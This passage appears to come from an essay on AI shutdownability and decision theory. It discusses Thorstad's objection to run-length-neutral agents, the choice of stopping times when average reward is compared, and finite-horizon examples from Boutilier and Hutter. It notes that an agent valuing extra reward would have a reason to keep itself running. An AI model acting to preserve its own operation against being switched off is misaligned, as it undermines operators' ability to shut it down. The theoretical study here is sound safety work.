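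Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still lose a lot. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 1,000. A conventional agent presses the button for the long game and collects 1,000 coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 500.5 on average, yet both agents are perfectly useful by this measure. The loss can be as large as we like, because a longer game can contain any number of coins.

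Losing some reward in this way is part of the proposal, because an agent that valued the extra coins would also have a reason to keep itself running. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how hard it would otherwise be to switch agents off. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for expecting a catastrophic failure to switch them off need substantial further assumptions.

The proposal doesn't remove the need for a convention either. Two endless runs have the same length, so an agent that gives some probability to never being switched off still needs a rule for comparing them. Even if every run is finite, an agent often has to choose a plan before it knows how long it will run. The best plan may depend on the length, so someone has to decide how much each possible length counts.

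### What a stopping time leaves open

The agent with doubling blocks shows how much can depend on this decision. Suppose it takes one step per second, and its operators judge it by its average reward up to the moment they switch it off. After 24 days, at the end of a block of 1s, its average is about 2/3. After 48½ days, at the end of the next block of 0s, it is 1/3, and after 97 days it is back to about 2/3. The agent therefore scores higher than a steady agent with an average of 1/2 if both are switched off after 24 days, but lower if they are switched off after 48½ days.

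Each of these runs is finite and has a definite average, but which agent looks better by this measure depends on when we compare them. An operator who wanted the agent with doubling blocks to look good could stop the test on day 24, and a competitor could insist on waiting another 24 days. A longer test doesn't help, because the average keeps swinging by the same amount.

The stopping time matters less when operators judge the toggling agent by its average, which is close to 1/2 after any large number of steps. Its last state still depends entirely on whether that number is odd or even. If the agent is in On at step 1, it is in Off at step 1,000,000 and in On at step 1,000,001. Stopping gives the agent a final state, which an endless run lacks, but the agent was not converging to that state.

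A known last step can also change what the agent should do. Boutilier and colleagues point out that in a fully observable problem, the best action can depend on the stage the agent has reached as well as its current state. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by operating a machine, and at any step it can instead sell the machine for 5 and earn nothing afterwards. If it knows its run will last 1,000 steps, it should sell at the last step, for a total of 1,004. In an endless run, it should never sell.

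Now suppose the agent has a 1% chance of stopping after each step and doesn't know when it will stop. Keeping the machine is worth 100 in expectation and selling it is worth 5. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never sells, even though its run is certain to end. Its best plan is the same as for an endless run, because it never knows it has reached its last step.

An agent that relies on a known last step can do badly if that step comes early. Hutter's lazy agent, for example, earns nothing if it expects 1,000 steps and somebody switches it off after 999.
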